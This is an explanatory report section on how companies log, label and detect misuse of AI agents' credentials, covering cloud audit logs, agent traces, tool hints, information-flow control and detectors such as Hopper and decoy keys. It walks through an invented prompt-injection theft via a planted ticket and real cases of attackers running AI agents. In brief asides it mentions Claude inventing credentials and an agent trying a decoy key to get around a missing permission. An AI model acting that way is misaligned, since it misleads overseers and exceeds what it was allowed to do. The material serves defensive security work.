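CloudTrail, Amazon's log of calls to its cloud services, has fields for most of the items in the table. AWS's sample entry for a read from one of its storage services records 28,441 bytes sent out. But according to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, the field for the service's response is empty when a request only reads something, so the entry identifies the file but doesn't show its contents. To find out whether a stolen file contained passwords, the company has to search its own copy, as Cloudflare did.

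### What common services log by default

| Log | On by default | Needs setting up or paying for | Default retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail | Management events, such as creating a user | Reads and writes of stored data; a longer record | 90 days |
| Microsoft Entra sign-ins | Sign-ins by people and by service principals | The requests made to Microsoft Graph after signing in | 7 days free, 30 days with a paid licence |
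| Azure Key Vault | No log of access to secrets | All of it, separately for each vault | Depends on the storage the customer pays for |
| GitHub enterprise audit log | Changes to settings, members and permissions; Git events | API requests; source addresses | 180 days, but 7 days for Git events |

By default, CloudTrail would not record the agent's read of the export file, or an intruder using the agent's role to copy every customer's export. AWS states in *Working with CloudTrail event history* that the free history covers only management events, for one account and one region at a time. Opening a stored file is a data event, which customers must pay for and turn on logging to record, according to AWS's *Logging data events with CloudTrail*. AWS does log each retrieval of a secret from its own secrets store.

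Office 365 IT Pros' *Interpreting SignIn Audit Records for Service Principals* (2025) confirms that Entra, Microsoft's identity service, records sign-ins by applications as well as people. A sign-in entry shows that the application obtained a token, but not what it did with the token. To see that, the company needs the log of requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to mail, files and directory data. Microsoft offers this log only with a paid licence, and customers must send the entries to their own storage or analysis tools to keep them. A company that upgrades from the free version after an incident sees at most the seven days of history that Microsoft had already kept.

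The Storm-2949 intruders read dozens of secrets from Key Vault. Dreymann, Azed and P. write in *Cloud forensics*, based on Microsoft's investigations of such cases, that without vault logging it is often hard to establish which secrets an intruder read. The affected company may then have to treat all of them as stolen. Logging needs no extra licence, though Microsoft's log analysis service charges for taking in and keeping the entries. Each entry records the caller's address and identity, the operation, the name of the requested secret and whether the request succeeded.

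Reading these entries takes some knowledge of the product. When someone downloads a certificate with its private key, the log records it as retrieving a secret, so searching only for certificate operations could miss the theft. Changes to who may open the vault appear in a separate log, the Azure subscription's activity log. The Storm-2949 intruders did both, so an investigator would need both logs to trace them.

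By default, GitHub keeps most audit log events for 180 days but Git events, which include copying a repository, for only seven, according to its *Accessing the audit log for your enterprise*. GitHub doesn't let customers on its Free and Team plans view Git events or API activity. Enterprises can record API requests by streaming the log to their own system, but they have to set this up before they need the record.

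GitHub also hides source addresses by default, although the address is one of the better ways to tell the agent's server from a thief's laptop. Displaying them may not help much with agents, because the feature excludes actions by a bot or automated system, according to GitHub's *Displaying IP addresses in the audit log for your enterprise*.

Cloudflare built its timeline of the Drift theft from Salesforce's logs. Google's record of an employee approving an outside application lasts six months by default on many subscriptions, as Trend Micro noted in the Vercel case.

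These periods seem short compared with the incidents. Salesloft announced the Drift theft 151 days after the intrusion began, and by then a 90-day history would have lost the first two months. GitHub's 180-day history would still have shown the attackers adding a guest user, but its Git events would have expired long before anyone looked for copied repositories.

### Whose action an entry records

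When several agents share an account, the access log records their actions under the same name. OpenAI had given many research workloads one credential for its package service, so no one could tell from a log entry alone which agent had used it.

AWS gives companies a way to tell apart agents that share a role. A program that takes on a role starts a session, and the session's name appears in the log entries that follow, so a company can give each agent's session a different name. An administrator can also require a source identity, which names the original user. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* describes how this name stays in the record even when a program uses one role to take on another. Neither method helps if a developer has given every agent the same session name and nobody has required a source identity.

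When an agent uses a person's token, the log may record the agent's actions under that person's name. The bug-report agent's code change, for example, may appear under the engineer's name. GitHub's token data helps separate her actions from the agent's to some extent, because her work in GitHub's web pages has no token attached, while the agent's requests carry the hash of its token. Each refresh produces a new access token with a new hash, so the agent's program should record each one. But a thief who copies the token produces the same hash as the agent, so the investigator still has to work out who held the token.

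GitHub has added better fields for its own coding agent, Copilot. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, these fields identify the actor as an agent and record the person who started the work and a session identifier. If another vendor's agent used the engineer's token, it would probably still appear as the engineer. CloudTrail has a comparable field that contains a vendor's account number when the vendor acts under AWS's temporary delegated access. Some tokens can also identify the user an agent represents, and a service can copy that into its log.

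### Joining entries with a task identifier

In the following invented log, the bug-report agent is handling two tickets at once. The table combines repeated reads into one row.

| Time (UTC) | System | Name in the log | Action | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Help desk | Agent's API key | Read ticket 812 | T-5521 |
| 09:14:04 | Help desk | Agent's API key | Read ticket 790 | T-5522 |
| 09:14:09 | Cloud storage | bug-report-agent | Read 1 customer's export, 28 KB | T-5521 |
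| 09:14:11 | Cloud storage | bug-report-agent | Read 340 customers' exports, 9.5 MB | T-5522 |
| 09:14:30 | Code repository | The engineer | Opened a code change | T-5521 |
| 09:14:38 | Help desk | Agent's API key | Attached a file to ticket 790 | T-5522 |
| 09:21:50 | Cloud storage | bug-report-agent | Read 2,100 customers' exports, 59 MB | None |

The task column connects ticket 790 with the 340 exports and the attachment. The ticket probably contains a planted instruction, and whoever sent it may now have other customers' files. Ticket 812 led to one small read and a code change, which is what the agent is for. Without the column, an investigator would see one agent using the same accounts within the same half minute and couldn't tell which ticket caused the large read.

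The last row has no task identifier. If the agent's program normally attaches one to everything it does, someone may have copied the role's credentials and used them elsewhere. A fault in the program could also have dropped the identifier, so the next thing to check is the source address.

Such a column is harder to produce than to read because the services don't share a field for it. On AWS, the program can start a session for each task and put the task's identifier in the session's name. For other services, it can keep a list that matches each task to the request identifiers it receives. Some AWS log entries include identifiers that AWS also returns to the caller, so an investigator can match them later. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* also lists a request identifier field. Matching by time alone is less reliable because CloudTrail records when a request finished, another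 service may record when it began, and an agent can make several calls in a second.

AWS also links some entries across customers. If one account uses an encryption key that belongs to another, both receive an entry with the same shared identifier, so two companies can compare their logs and tell that the entries record the same event.

### The agent's own trace

The record agent software keeps of its conversations and tool calls is often called a trace. In July 2026, GitHub began a public preview that lets enterprises stream this record for Copilot continuously or retrieve the last 48 hours of it, once they switch the feature on, according to GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026). Code changes by Copilot's cloud agent also carry a permanent link to the session's log and credit the person who assigned the task as co-author, a feature GitHub announced in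 March in *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026).

The trace is the best place to look for a reason. In the invented case, it would contain the text of ticket 790 and whatever the model wrote before opening 340 files.

The storage service's log is stronger evidence of what happened than the agent's trace. The service writes each entry itself when it handles a request, and the agent normally has no permission to edit it. The trace may be on a machine that the agent or an intruder controls, and it covers only what went through the agent's program, so it doesn't show a thief using a copied token. The model's own statements can also be false. For example, Claude invented credentials in the intrusions Anthropic reported in 2025.

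Developers can't rely on their tools to protect the audit record. Dantuluri and Sundi found no complete, tamper-evident record in the default versions of three popular agent frameworks or in the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules. They ran only one of the frameworks, LangGraph, and judged the rest from their code or specification. The finding is less firm for the protocol than for the frameworks, because another table in their paper gives the protocol partial credit for auditing.

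A company learns the most by comparing the storage log with the agent's trace, as Hugging Face did when it recovered the intruding agents' logs. A request that appears only in the storage log suggests that someone used the credential outside the agent. If a request appears only in the trace, it may never have reached the service, or the service may not log that kind of request.

### Altered and missing entries

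An intruder with enough access may try to erase the evidence. Customers cannot alter CloudTrail's free 90-day history, so someone who takes over a customer's account shouldn't be able to either. The history also remains if someone disables the customer's own, longer log. But it includes only management events, and the entries about stored data go to files or databases that the customer manages. CloudTrail can check whether anyone has changed or deleted a log file since delivery, according to *AWS CloudTrail*, a summary by the training site Tutorials Dojo. If the check fails, the company can recover the lost evidence from a second copy, provided it keeps one in a separate account that neither the agents nor their usual administrators can write to.

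GitHub lets users delete the logs of its build pipelines, but the deletion leaves an entry in the audit log, as the deleted export job did at Cloudflare. The pipeline logs contain only what each step printed, so a program that sends data over the network without printing anything may leave no trace in them. GitHub destroys the machines it supplies for these jobs when the job ends, and no other record of what happened on them remains.

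A log can be missing information even if no one has tampered with it. AWS may deliver an entry late because of heavy traffic or an outage, and it adds a note giving the reason. An empty log an hour after a suspected theft is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. AWS also leaves out a request's parameters if they exceed 100 KB.

### Secrets and personal data in logs

Logs can expose the secrets they are supposed to help protect. When someone enters a wrong user name at AWS's console, CloudTrail records a fixed placeholder in place of the text entered, because people sometimes type their password in that box. GitHub removes known secrets from pipeline logs, although an altered key got past this filter in Microsoft's test with Claude Code. A Key Vault log entry contains a secret's name but not its value, though even the name can help an intruder if it identifies the password for an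 emergency administrator account.

Traces contain much more. GitHub's Copilot stream includes the body of each request and response, up to a size limit, so it can hold source code, customers' messages and any key that entered the model's context. Source addresses can also be personal data, and GitHub makes customers responsible for any legal obligations that come with displaying them.

It seems sensible to let fewer people read the traces than the access logs. With a task identifier, an investigator can go from a suspicious log entry to that session's trace without searching through everyone's conversations. Deleting traces early would protect privacy further, but a company that discovers an intrusion after five months may then know what its agent did without being able to find out why.

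### Activity the customer cannot see

Some activity never appears in a log that the customer can read. GitHub's audit logs don't include page views or browsing, so a thief with the engineer's session cookie could read private code in a browser without the log recording each page. If staff use personal GitHub accounts, the company's log also omits what happens in repositories those accounts own. If the agent's token can write to the engineer's old personal project, for example, her employer would have no record of the changes.

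A customer's own logs also don't record what happens inside a vendor's systems. Drift's customers could see the stolen tokens in use at Salesforce, but the theft took place in Salesloft's cloud environment, where only Salesloft could have logged it. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* describes a lab test in which the security company Darktrace showed that someone with a stolen API key could direct a coding agent and take data out through the model provider's own services. On any such platform, the customer's chance of noticing depends partly on whether the provider lets it see what someone writes there.

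## Labelling credentials and accesses by risk

A risk label is a category, such as "restricted" or "high", that indicates how harmful misuse of a credential, permission, tool or logged access would be. In an access log, a read of a customer's export file looks much like a read of the meeting-room calendar. A reviewer can tell them apart quickly only if someone has decided beforehand which resources matter and recorded that decision in a label.

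### What carries a label and who assigns it

| What carries the label | Who usually assigns it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The company or employee responsible for it | Customers' exports are confidential |
| Permission | The service that offers it | Google classes reading mail as restricted |
| Tool | The developer of the tool server | The file-search tool only reads |
| Credential | The company's security team | The vault owner's credential is critical |
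| Single access | Software that processes the log | Deleting customer records is critical |

A credential's risk label should depend on everything it can be used to reach, including other credentials. If a help desk API key can read an old ticket that contains a cloud administrator's key, both keys should have the same label.

The people who assign labels also have different information. Google knows what a mail permission allows, but not whether the mailbox belongs to the head of payroll or an intern.

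### Google's classes of permission

Google sorts its OAuth scopes into three classes. As Google defines them for Gmail, non-sensitive scopes give the least access and require only a basic check of the application. Sensitive scopes give access to specific user data and require a further review. Restricted scopes give wide access, and an application that stores or transmits data obtained with them must go through a security assessment.

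Google's review of a sensitive scope can take up to 10 days, according to its *Sensitive scope verification*. The developer has to explain why a narrower scope wouldn't be enough and provide a video of how the application uses the data. Applications that a company builds only for its own staff are exempt, so a company that builds an internal mail agent has to judge the risk itself.

Permission to read mail is classed as restricted, even if the application sees only the headers. Permission to send mail on the user's behalf is classed as sensitive, and one scope that lets an add-on send mail while the user is working with it is non-sensitive. This order makes sense for privacy, since a mailbox may hold years of correspondence and sending a new message doesn't by itself expose any of it. But someone who has misled an agent can have it send stolen data out by mail. The restricted class also includes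 both permission to read mail and permission to permanently delete all of it, so an administrator who sees only the class can't tell which an application has.

ManagedMethods, which advises schools on Google permissions, uses four risk levels that give more weight to the action. Reading potentially sensitive data is medium risk, changing or deleting sensitive data is high, and administrative control is critical. But it tells schools to treat any access to student data, email or files as high risk, even if the application can only read them.

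### Hints attached to tools

The Model Context Protocol lets the developer of a tool server attach four hints to each tool, indicating whether it only reads, whether its changes can be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with the outside world (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool without hints counts as one that can make destructive changes, is unsafe to call repeatedly, and may return text from outsiders.

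These hints don't cover how sensitive the data is. A developer can truthfully mark a tool that reads passwords from a vault as read-only, but the Storm-2949 intruders got into the production application by reading a vault. A proposal to add hints about trust and sensitivity was still a draft in April 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*.

The developer of a malicious tool can also mark it as read-only and have it delete files. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July specification, therefore requires the agent's application to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original design how an application could use a hint that it couldn't trust. The maintainers answer that a company can base rules on hints from its own servers but should treat hints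 from unknown servers as information at best. In practice, most applications trust any server that the user has installed.

Honest developers often leave the hints out. Only one of the 18 tools in the protocol's own example server had them before *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026) added them to all 18. The maintainers accepted the change in May 2026, more than a year after the hints entered the specification.

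### Scores that change with behaviour

Risk levels in Microsoft Entra change with what an account does, unlike Google's classes and the protocol's hints, which stay the same however someone uses the access. Microsoft rates the risk as low, medium or high according to its confidence that an unauthorized person has the account's credentials.

This risk level measures how suspicious an agent's account looks, but not how much harm its misuse could do. An agent that can only book meeting rooms could get a high risk level because its secret has appeared on GitHub, while an agent that can read every customer's records gets none as long as it behaves normally. A company needs both kinds of information to decide which account to examine first, and combining them can also make alerts more precise.

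For machine identities, Microsoft spends 2 to 60 days learning how each one normally signs in, then looks for sign-ins with an unfamiliar network address, country, client program, target or type of credential. An authorized change to the program's settings can also trigger this detection. The detection does not cover managed identities, including the kind of virtual machine identity whose token the Storm-2949 intruders tried to use on the vault.

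Entra has separate detections for AI agents. According to Microsoft, the signals include access to unfamiliar resources, a sudden rise in sign-ins, and failed attempts to open something the agent has no permission for. Entra calculates all of them after the sign-in, and the results can take up to 48 hours to appear in its reports. The score could help an investigator afterwards but would probably arrive too late to stop a theft like the five-minute one described earlier.

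Microsoft (2026) describes a second score for agents, based on how likely an agent's behaviour is to expose sensitive data or break company rules. The same agent could score high on one Microsoft scale and low on the other, so anyone reading the level needs to know which product it came from.

### A labelling table and six accesses

A company can label a single access by asking how sensitive the resource is and what the action does to it. This is one invented scheme:

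| Resource | Read | Change | Delete | Grant access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, such as room bookings | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internal, such as tickets and code | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Sensitive, such as customer records and passwords | High | High | Critical | Critical |

Applied to six invented accesses by the bug-report agent, it gives these labels:

| Access | Resource | Action | Label |
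|---|---|---|---|
| Checks when a meeting room is free | Routine | Read | Low |
| Reads a customer's ticket | Internal | Read | Medium |
| Reads a customer's export | Sensitive | Read | High |
| Attaches a file to the ticket | Internal | Change | Medium |
| Deletes an old version of the code | Internal | Delete | High |
| Gives a new application access to the customer database | Sensitive | Grant access | Critical |

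Granting a new application access ranks above reading because the application can keep reading after the agent has finished. The company could also use these labels to decide which permissions an agent gets.

The scheme has no column for sending data out. It treats the attachment as a small change to a ticket, whatever the file contains.

### Combinations that single labels miss

In the invented log described earlier, the agent read ticket 790, opened 340 customers' exports and attached a file to the ticket. Those accesses would be labelled medium, high and medium risk. The labels would be the same if the agent read a genuine ticket, opened that customer's export and attached a corrected copy. The number of files differs here, but an attacker who wanted one competitor's data would need to open only one.

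The data-theft pattern described earlier, which Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Model Context Protocol cites a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a tool server for the calendar and a tool that runs code. Users often connect tools from several servers in one session, so the developer of any one server can't know whether the combination is dangerous. An email service alone may give an agent all three elements, since the agent can read private mail, receive strangers' messages and send replies.

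A useful rule has to consider which data is going to whom. Blocking an agent, or asking a person, whenever all three are present would interrupt every job the bug-report agent does, because customers write the tickets and expect an answer based on their own data.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and keeps them attached as a program copies and combines it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, an agent system built at Microsoft that works this way:

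1. When a tool returns data, the system labels it as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it.
2. If the model reads the data, the labels apply to the whole conversation. One untrusted item makes the conversation untrusted, and the permitted readers shrink to the people who may read everything in it.
3. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with the company's policy. It can allow a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced the decision, and a message only if every recipient may read its contents.

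If R₁ is the set of permitted readers for one file and R₂ is the set for another, only readers in R₁ ∩ R₂ may see text drawn from both. The system allows a message containing that text to go to recipients T only if T ⊆ R₁ ∩ R₂. In the example, staff and the customer it concerns may read each export. Only staff may read a file that combines 340 customers' exports, so the system would block attaching it to ticket 790. A customer could still receive their own export.

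Under step 2, an agent that reads an outsider's ticket could then do very little. To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted text where the model can't see it and gives the model only a name for it. The model can use the name to pass the text to a tool, or to have a separate model, which has no tools, read the text and answer a question. If the answer can only be yes or no, a planted instruction can influence the agent by at most one bit.

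Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted instructions. An ordinary agent running on GPT-4o carried out 152 of the attacks. FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks turned off and none with them on. The benchmark's scoring recorded three successful attacks against the full system, but the researchers rejected these after inspecting them by hand. They did not count as successes any calls that the checks had blocked, messages that the policy permitted, or attacks that only altered some text, so an attacker might still be able to falsify a summary.

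The labels in this test were also unusually good, because the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company would have to guess where attacks would come from. The result is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't show how often a company would get them right.

### The cost of too many strict labels

The checks also stopped useful work. The researchers measured how many tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking:

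| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

When the whole conversation had a single label, the ordinary agent failed most of the banking and Slack tasks it could otherwise complete. FIDES completed some of these by keeping untrusted text away from the model. Some of the remaining failures were the model's mistakes, such as confusing the names of stored texts, and a newer model might make fewer of them. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

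However, a better model can't fix all of them. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent. A company that wants an agent to pay invoices as written has to trust the invoices, have a person check them, or do without the agent.

### Outdated labels and approval fatigue

Labels go out of date when the data or the rules change. The table above labels tickets as internal, but that label became wrong when a colleague pasted a password into one. Vendors' labels can also be out of date. In April 2021, a developer noticed that Google's console still listed a fitness-data scope as sensitive, although Google was due to make it restricted that spring (Howe, 2021, *OAuth*).

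An approval can also remain in force after the label it was based on has changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes giving each approval a version number. If the agent's authority shrinks while a trade is queued, the system rejects the trade because the approval's version is no longer current. Shajari tested this only in a simulated trading system.

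When the labels leave a decision open, many designs ask a person to decide. The protocol's specification recommends that someone always be able to refuse a tool call and that the application show the call's inputs first. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, which is similar to the reflexive approval South expects, but they didn't measure it. Model Context Protocol reports that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead. That shows the prompts are unpopular with these developers, but not how often people wrongly approve them.

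No risk level in the labelling table is a good threshold for these prompts. If the bug-report agent asked before every high-risk access, it would interrupt an engineer for almost every ticket, because almost every ticket requires an export. If it asked only before critical accesses, the theft through ticket 790 would go ahead without a prompt. It would be better to ask when data is about to reach someone who isn't among its permitted readers, which should be rare in the agent's normal work.

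## Detecting misuse from access logs

A detection system checks log entries as they arrive and raises an alert when they meet a predefined condition. The condition can involve a single entry, an identity's past behaviour, a sequence of entries from several systems, or a planted credential that nobody has a reason to use.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule needs the log entries and a short record of earlier ones. A company could apply these three to the bug-report agent:

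| Rule | Input | Alerts when | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New source | The addresses each credential has used before | A credential arrives from any other address | An intruder working from the company's own servers |
| First vault read | The secrets each identity has read before | An identity reads a secret for the first time | Theft through an identity that reads the secret every day |
| Burst of refusals | Refused requests in the last ten minutes | One identity gets more than 20 refusals | An intruder whose stolen credential permits everything they try |

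The new-source rule suits an agent that runs on a server, because such an agent always calls from the same few addresses. A similar check would have flagged the Drift attackers' first login at Cloudflare. Elastic sells ready-made versions of such rules. One alerts when a long-lived AWS key is used from an unfamiliar address, and another alerts when someone reads several secrets in quick succession.

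An intruder can get around the new-source rule by working from inside. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case from Google's incident responders in which an attacker took over an organization's cloud systems and ran a group of AI agents from there, so the agents' traffic came from legitimate addresses. The campaign collected thousands of other parties' credentials, and the attacker planned, built and ran it in under six hours.

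In an intrusion that began on 28 November 2025, the attacker used AWS keys found in public storage. The keys belonged to a user with permission to read almost everything, and according to Sysdig, the security company that investigated, the attacker used them to list resources in at least ten AWS services, including the secrets store. A refusal rule would have missed these requests because they were permitted. But Techzine's *Attackers exploit LLMs to gain admin rights in AWS* reports that the attacker also tried to take on roles in accounts that didn't belong to the organization. A refusal rule might have caught these attempts, which Sysdig's researchers consider typical of AI-generated actions.

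### Comparison with past behaviour

This method uses several weeks of log entries to summarise an identity's normal behaviour, such as its working hours, the resources it opens and the amount of data it reads. It then compares each new hour, day or task with that summary and alerts when the difference exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the bug-report agent opens an average of 300 exports a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the number usually varies) of 60. In the invented theft through ticket 790, it opened 340 extra exports. That would bring the day's total to 640, about 5.7 standard deviations above the average ((640 − 300) / 60). Few companies would set their alert threshold higher than that. Counting exports per ticket works even better, because the agent normally opens only one or two for each ticket. An alert could then come within seconds, without waiting for the daily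 total.

If the attacker wanted only one competitor's export, neither count would look unusual. The method also has nothing to compare a new agent with, and if an intruder was active during the learning period, the intruder's behaviour will count as normal. The Drift attackers were in Salesloft's systems for about five months, longer than most learning periods.

### Why agents can be hard to baseline

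A general-purpose agent does whatever its users ask, so its normal behaviour varies widely. A coding agent may spend one week changing web pages and the next moving a database, which requires credentials it has never used before. Its behaviour can also change suddenly when the company connects a new tool or the vendor updates the model. If several agents share an account, the log mixes their behaviour together.

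A narrow agent's normal behavior should be easier to establish than a person's. The bug-report agent opens the same four systems from the same server, and its access pattern isn't affected by holidays or team changes. Ordinary automation can be extremely regular. In Dropbox's login records, about 30 recurring combinations of machines and account names produced over 16 million logins. Those logins came from fixed scripts, however, and an agent that reads customers' tickets will vary more.

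Attackers can also hide among the many things people let AI applications do. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* describes two such cases from Elastic's 2026 threat report, which covers intrusions and research from April to September. In one, an attacker connected remotely to a Windows computer and used Claude Code to prepare tools and open a hidden connection to an outside server. In the other, commands run through ChatGPT's desktop application on a Mac read an internal document about the company's infrastructure and then opened the user's saved passwords. The attackers already had access to both computers, so the cases don't show a flaw in either application.

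DQ Channels points out that an alert for every unusual action by such an application would overwhelm the security team, while trusting every approved application would let these attackers through. Elastic recommends learning each environment's normal activity and combining signals from computers, cloud services and identity systems. Elastic sells software that does this, but the second case supports its advice. The saved passwords were opened on the Mac, so other systems' access logs would have recorded nothing until someone used one of the passwords.

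### Sequences of logins

Heat-ray mapped the routes an attacker could take through a company's machines. A later system, *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021), searched for routes that someone appeared to have taken, using records of 784 million successful logins among 2,327 Dropbox machines over 15 months.

Looking for unusual logins was not enough. An alert for every login along a route nobody had recently used would have produced more than 24,000 alerts, mostly because people were on call, had just returned from leave or needed a machine they rarely used. Ho and colleagues instead looked for two things that an attacker moving through a network usually has to do: switch to someone else's credentials, and reach a machine that the first victim couldn't open. Hopper works as follows:

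1. For each login, it finds earlier logins into the machine that the new one came from, going back 24 hours. Together these form possible paths.
2. It treats the person at the start of a path as responsible for all of it, and checks whether a later login used another account.
3. If the account clearly changed, it alerts when the path reaches a machine that the first person hasn't used in the past 30 days.
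4. If it can't tell who made the later login, it scores how rare the path is and alerts only on the most suspicious ones. The company sets roughly how many of these alerts it wants per day.

Suppose someone logs in to a shared server from the engineer's laptop, and an administrator's account then logs in from that server to the machine that manages everyone's permissions. If the administrator hasn't used the server for two days, the person who logged in from the laptop has clearly switched to her account. If she used the server an hour ago, she may have made the second login herself, so Hopper has to rely on the score.

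Hopper detected 309 of 327 attacks, or 94.5%, and raised about nine false alarms a day. The best earlier detector, which judged each login separately, raised nearly eight times as many false alarms when it caught the same number of attacks. When limited to about as many false alarms as Hopper, it caught fewer than half of the attacks.

Ho and colleagues simulated 326 of the 327 attacks, because Dropbox knew of no real attack in its data. The other was an exercise by Dropbox's professional attackers, and the researchers didn't look at its records until they had finished designing Hopper. Hopper ranked the exercise as the most suspicious path of that day. This exercise is the fairest part of the test, though only a single case.

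Nine of the 18 missed attacks involved wrong information about a machine or its owner. The other nine followed routes that the real users had taken on at least three earlier days. Hopper would have caught those nine with a limit of 11 scored alerts a day instead of five.

### From human logins to agents

These results come from a network whose users were people. Ho and colleagues assumed an attacker would move between machines manually, so they removed routine automated logins from the data before searching it. They also ignored about 42,000 short paths in which employees used service accounts. This was reasonable at Dropbox, where the security team reviewed the exclusions and most of these accounts had very limited permissions. A company that did the same today might exclude its AI agents' logins, even though some agents have much wider permissions.

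Hopper's first condition detects some kinds of agent misuse but not others. An agent that finds an administrator's key in a configuration file and uses it has switched credentials, and a program that compares each credential with its assigned owner could detect the switch. In the theft through ticket 790, the agent used its own credentials throughout, so Hopper would class that path as harmless. The same problem occurs wherever accounts have too much access, because an attacker then doesn't need a second credential. Ho and colleagues say that companies with such accounts would gain more from fixing their permissions than from any detector.

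The 24-hour limit is another weakness, since malware could wait for it to pass before making the next login. When the researchers doubled the limit, the detection rate fell to 89.9% and the number of false alarms stayed about the same.

### Alerts spread over weeks and identities

A recent intrusion into AWS accounts had a much longer pause. From 30 September to 16 October 2026, someone used eight stolen machine and user identities in four accounts, all from one address. The server at that address was running CyberStrikeAI, an open-source program that connects AI agents to hacking tools. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* reconstructed the intrusion from CloudTrail logs.

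The attacker first checked which identities the stolen keys belonged to, then read secrets. Later that day, the attacker read the startup scripts of 56 machines, using 56 requests in 141 milliseconds. Such scripts often contain passwords, but nobody has confirmed what these held. On 2 October, the attacker went from reading data to sending commands to machines.

Elastic's rules raised 78 alerts, none rated above medium, according to Cybersecurity360's *Intrusione CyberStrikeAI su AWS*. There were 65 on the first day, eight on the second and two on the third. Three more followed after 14 days without any, and these looked like routine checks by unrelated accounts. Only the source address connected them to the first 75. A system that groups alerts within a fixed period of a few hours or days would have treated them as new and probably unimportant.

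Elastic recommends grouping low- and medium-severity alerts by source address over a flexible period. This would have worked in Elastic's case but might not in Google's, where the agents changed addresses automatically. Elastic can't say why the attacker paused or whether an AI model made the decisions.

Some signs of misuse appear only when a company compares the logs of several identities. Express Computer's *AI supercharges cloud attacks* describes an intrusion, investigated by the security firm Sygnia, in which the attacker used several AWS credentials almost simultaneously from the same address with the same client software. Each credential's log might look normal by itself. A rule that counts the credentials used from each address would detect this pattern, but a company that runs many agents on one server would have to exempt that server, and the rule would then miss the same pattern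 there.

Other patterns extend across companies. In October 2026, an attacker used credentials from an AWS account associated with the vendor Qubole to enter its customers' accounts through roles the customers had created for the vendor. According to *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026), the data security company Sentra recognised the attack because it saw suspicious activity at several of its own customers. A single customer might have seen only a trusted vendor using the role created for it.

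### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a key that looks real but grants no access. The company plants it somewhere an intruder is likely to search, such as an environment file or an old ticket, and records the location. Because the key has no legitimate use, a single logged attempt to use it is enough for an alert. If each hiding place has its own decoy, the alert also shows where the intruder has been.

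Decoys rely on intruders testing the credentials they find. The attacker in the CyberStrikeAI case began by checking stolen keys, and OpenAI's agents checked 14 Hugging Face tokens before sharing them. In GitGuardian's test, ARTEX was good at finding planted secrets, but the model refused to use them, so decoys would not have triggered an alert.

False alarms should be rare, but an employee may try a decoy key out of curiosity, or a security scanner may check whether it works. The company's own agent might also try it to get around a missing permission, which is worth knowing about even without an attacker. Agents can also make a decoy's original location a less reliable clue to where an intruder found it. In Li and colleagues' experiments, agents copied planted credentials to new places during routine work, so an intruder might find a decoy somewhere the company never put it.

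A decoy does not detect an intruder who never uses it, such as a thief who needs only the credential already in hand or someone who recognises the decoy as fake. Prompt injection can also avoid decoys because the misled agent uses its normal credentials.

Decoy data covers part of this gap. Suppose the company has 2,500 export files and ten of them belong to invented customers. No genuine ticket should lead the agent to open one of those ten, so opening one raises an alert. If an attacker gets the agent to open 340 exports at random, the chance of missing all ten decoys is about (1 − 340/2,500)¹⁰, or 23%, so the chance of an alert is about 77%. If the attacker asks only for a competitor's real file, the decoys won't raise an alert.

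### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Let m be the number of malicious accesses, b the number of harmless ones, d the share of malicious accesses that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. Its precision, which is the share of alerts that are real, is:

dm / (dm + fb)

Suppose a company has 2 million accesses a day and 20 of them are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The company could instead examine only the 20,000 accesses labelled high-risk, which include 15 of the 20 malicious ones.

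| | All accesses | High-risk accesses only |
|---|---|---|
| Accesses examined | 2,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Malicious accesses among them | 20 | 15 |
| Real alerts | 18 | 13.5 |
| False alerts | About 2,000 | About 20 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 40% |
| Share of all 20 detected | 90% | 67.5% |

Two thousand false alerts a day is far too many for most teams to read, so they could easily miss the 18 real ones. About 34 alerts is manageable, but the detector then does not check five of the malicious accesses, so it finds 67.5% of them overall instead of 90%. To reach even 50% precision on the full log, the company would have to cut false alerts to about nine per million accesses.

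The lower detection rate matters less if all 20 malicious accesses belong to one intrusion, because the company needs to catch only one of them to start investigating. But if the five unexamined accesses are a separate theft, from tickets that someone wrongly labelled as harmless, the company will miss that theft entirely.

Hopper's false alarm rate was 0.12%, close to the rate in this example. That produced only nine false alarms a day because Ho and colleagues had first filtered out more than 99% of the logins. Without the filtering, the same rate would have produced more than 2,000 a day.

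### Detection in time to act

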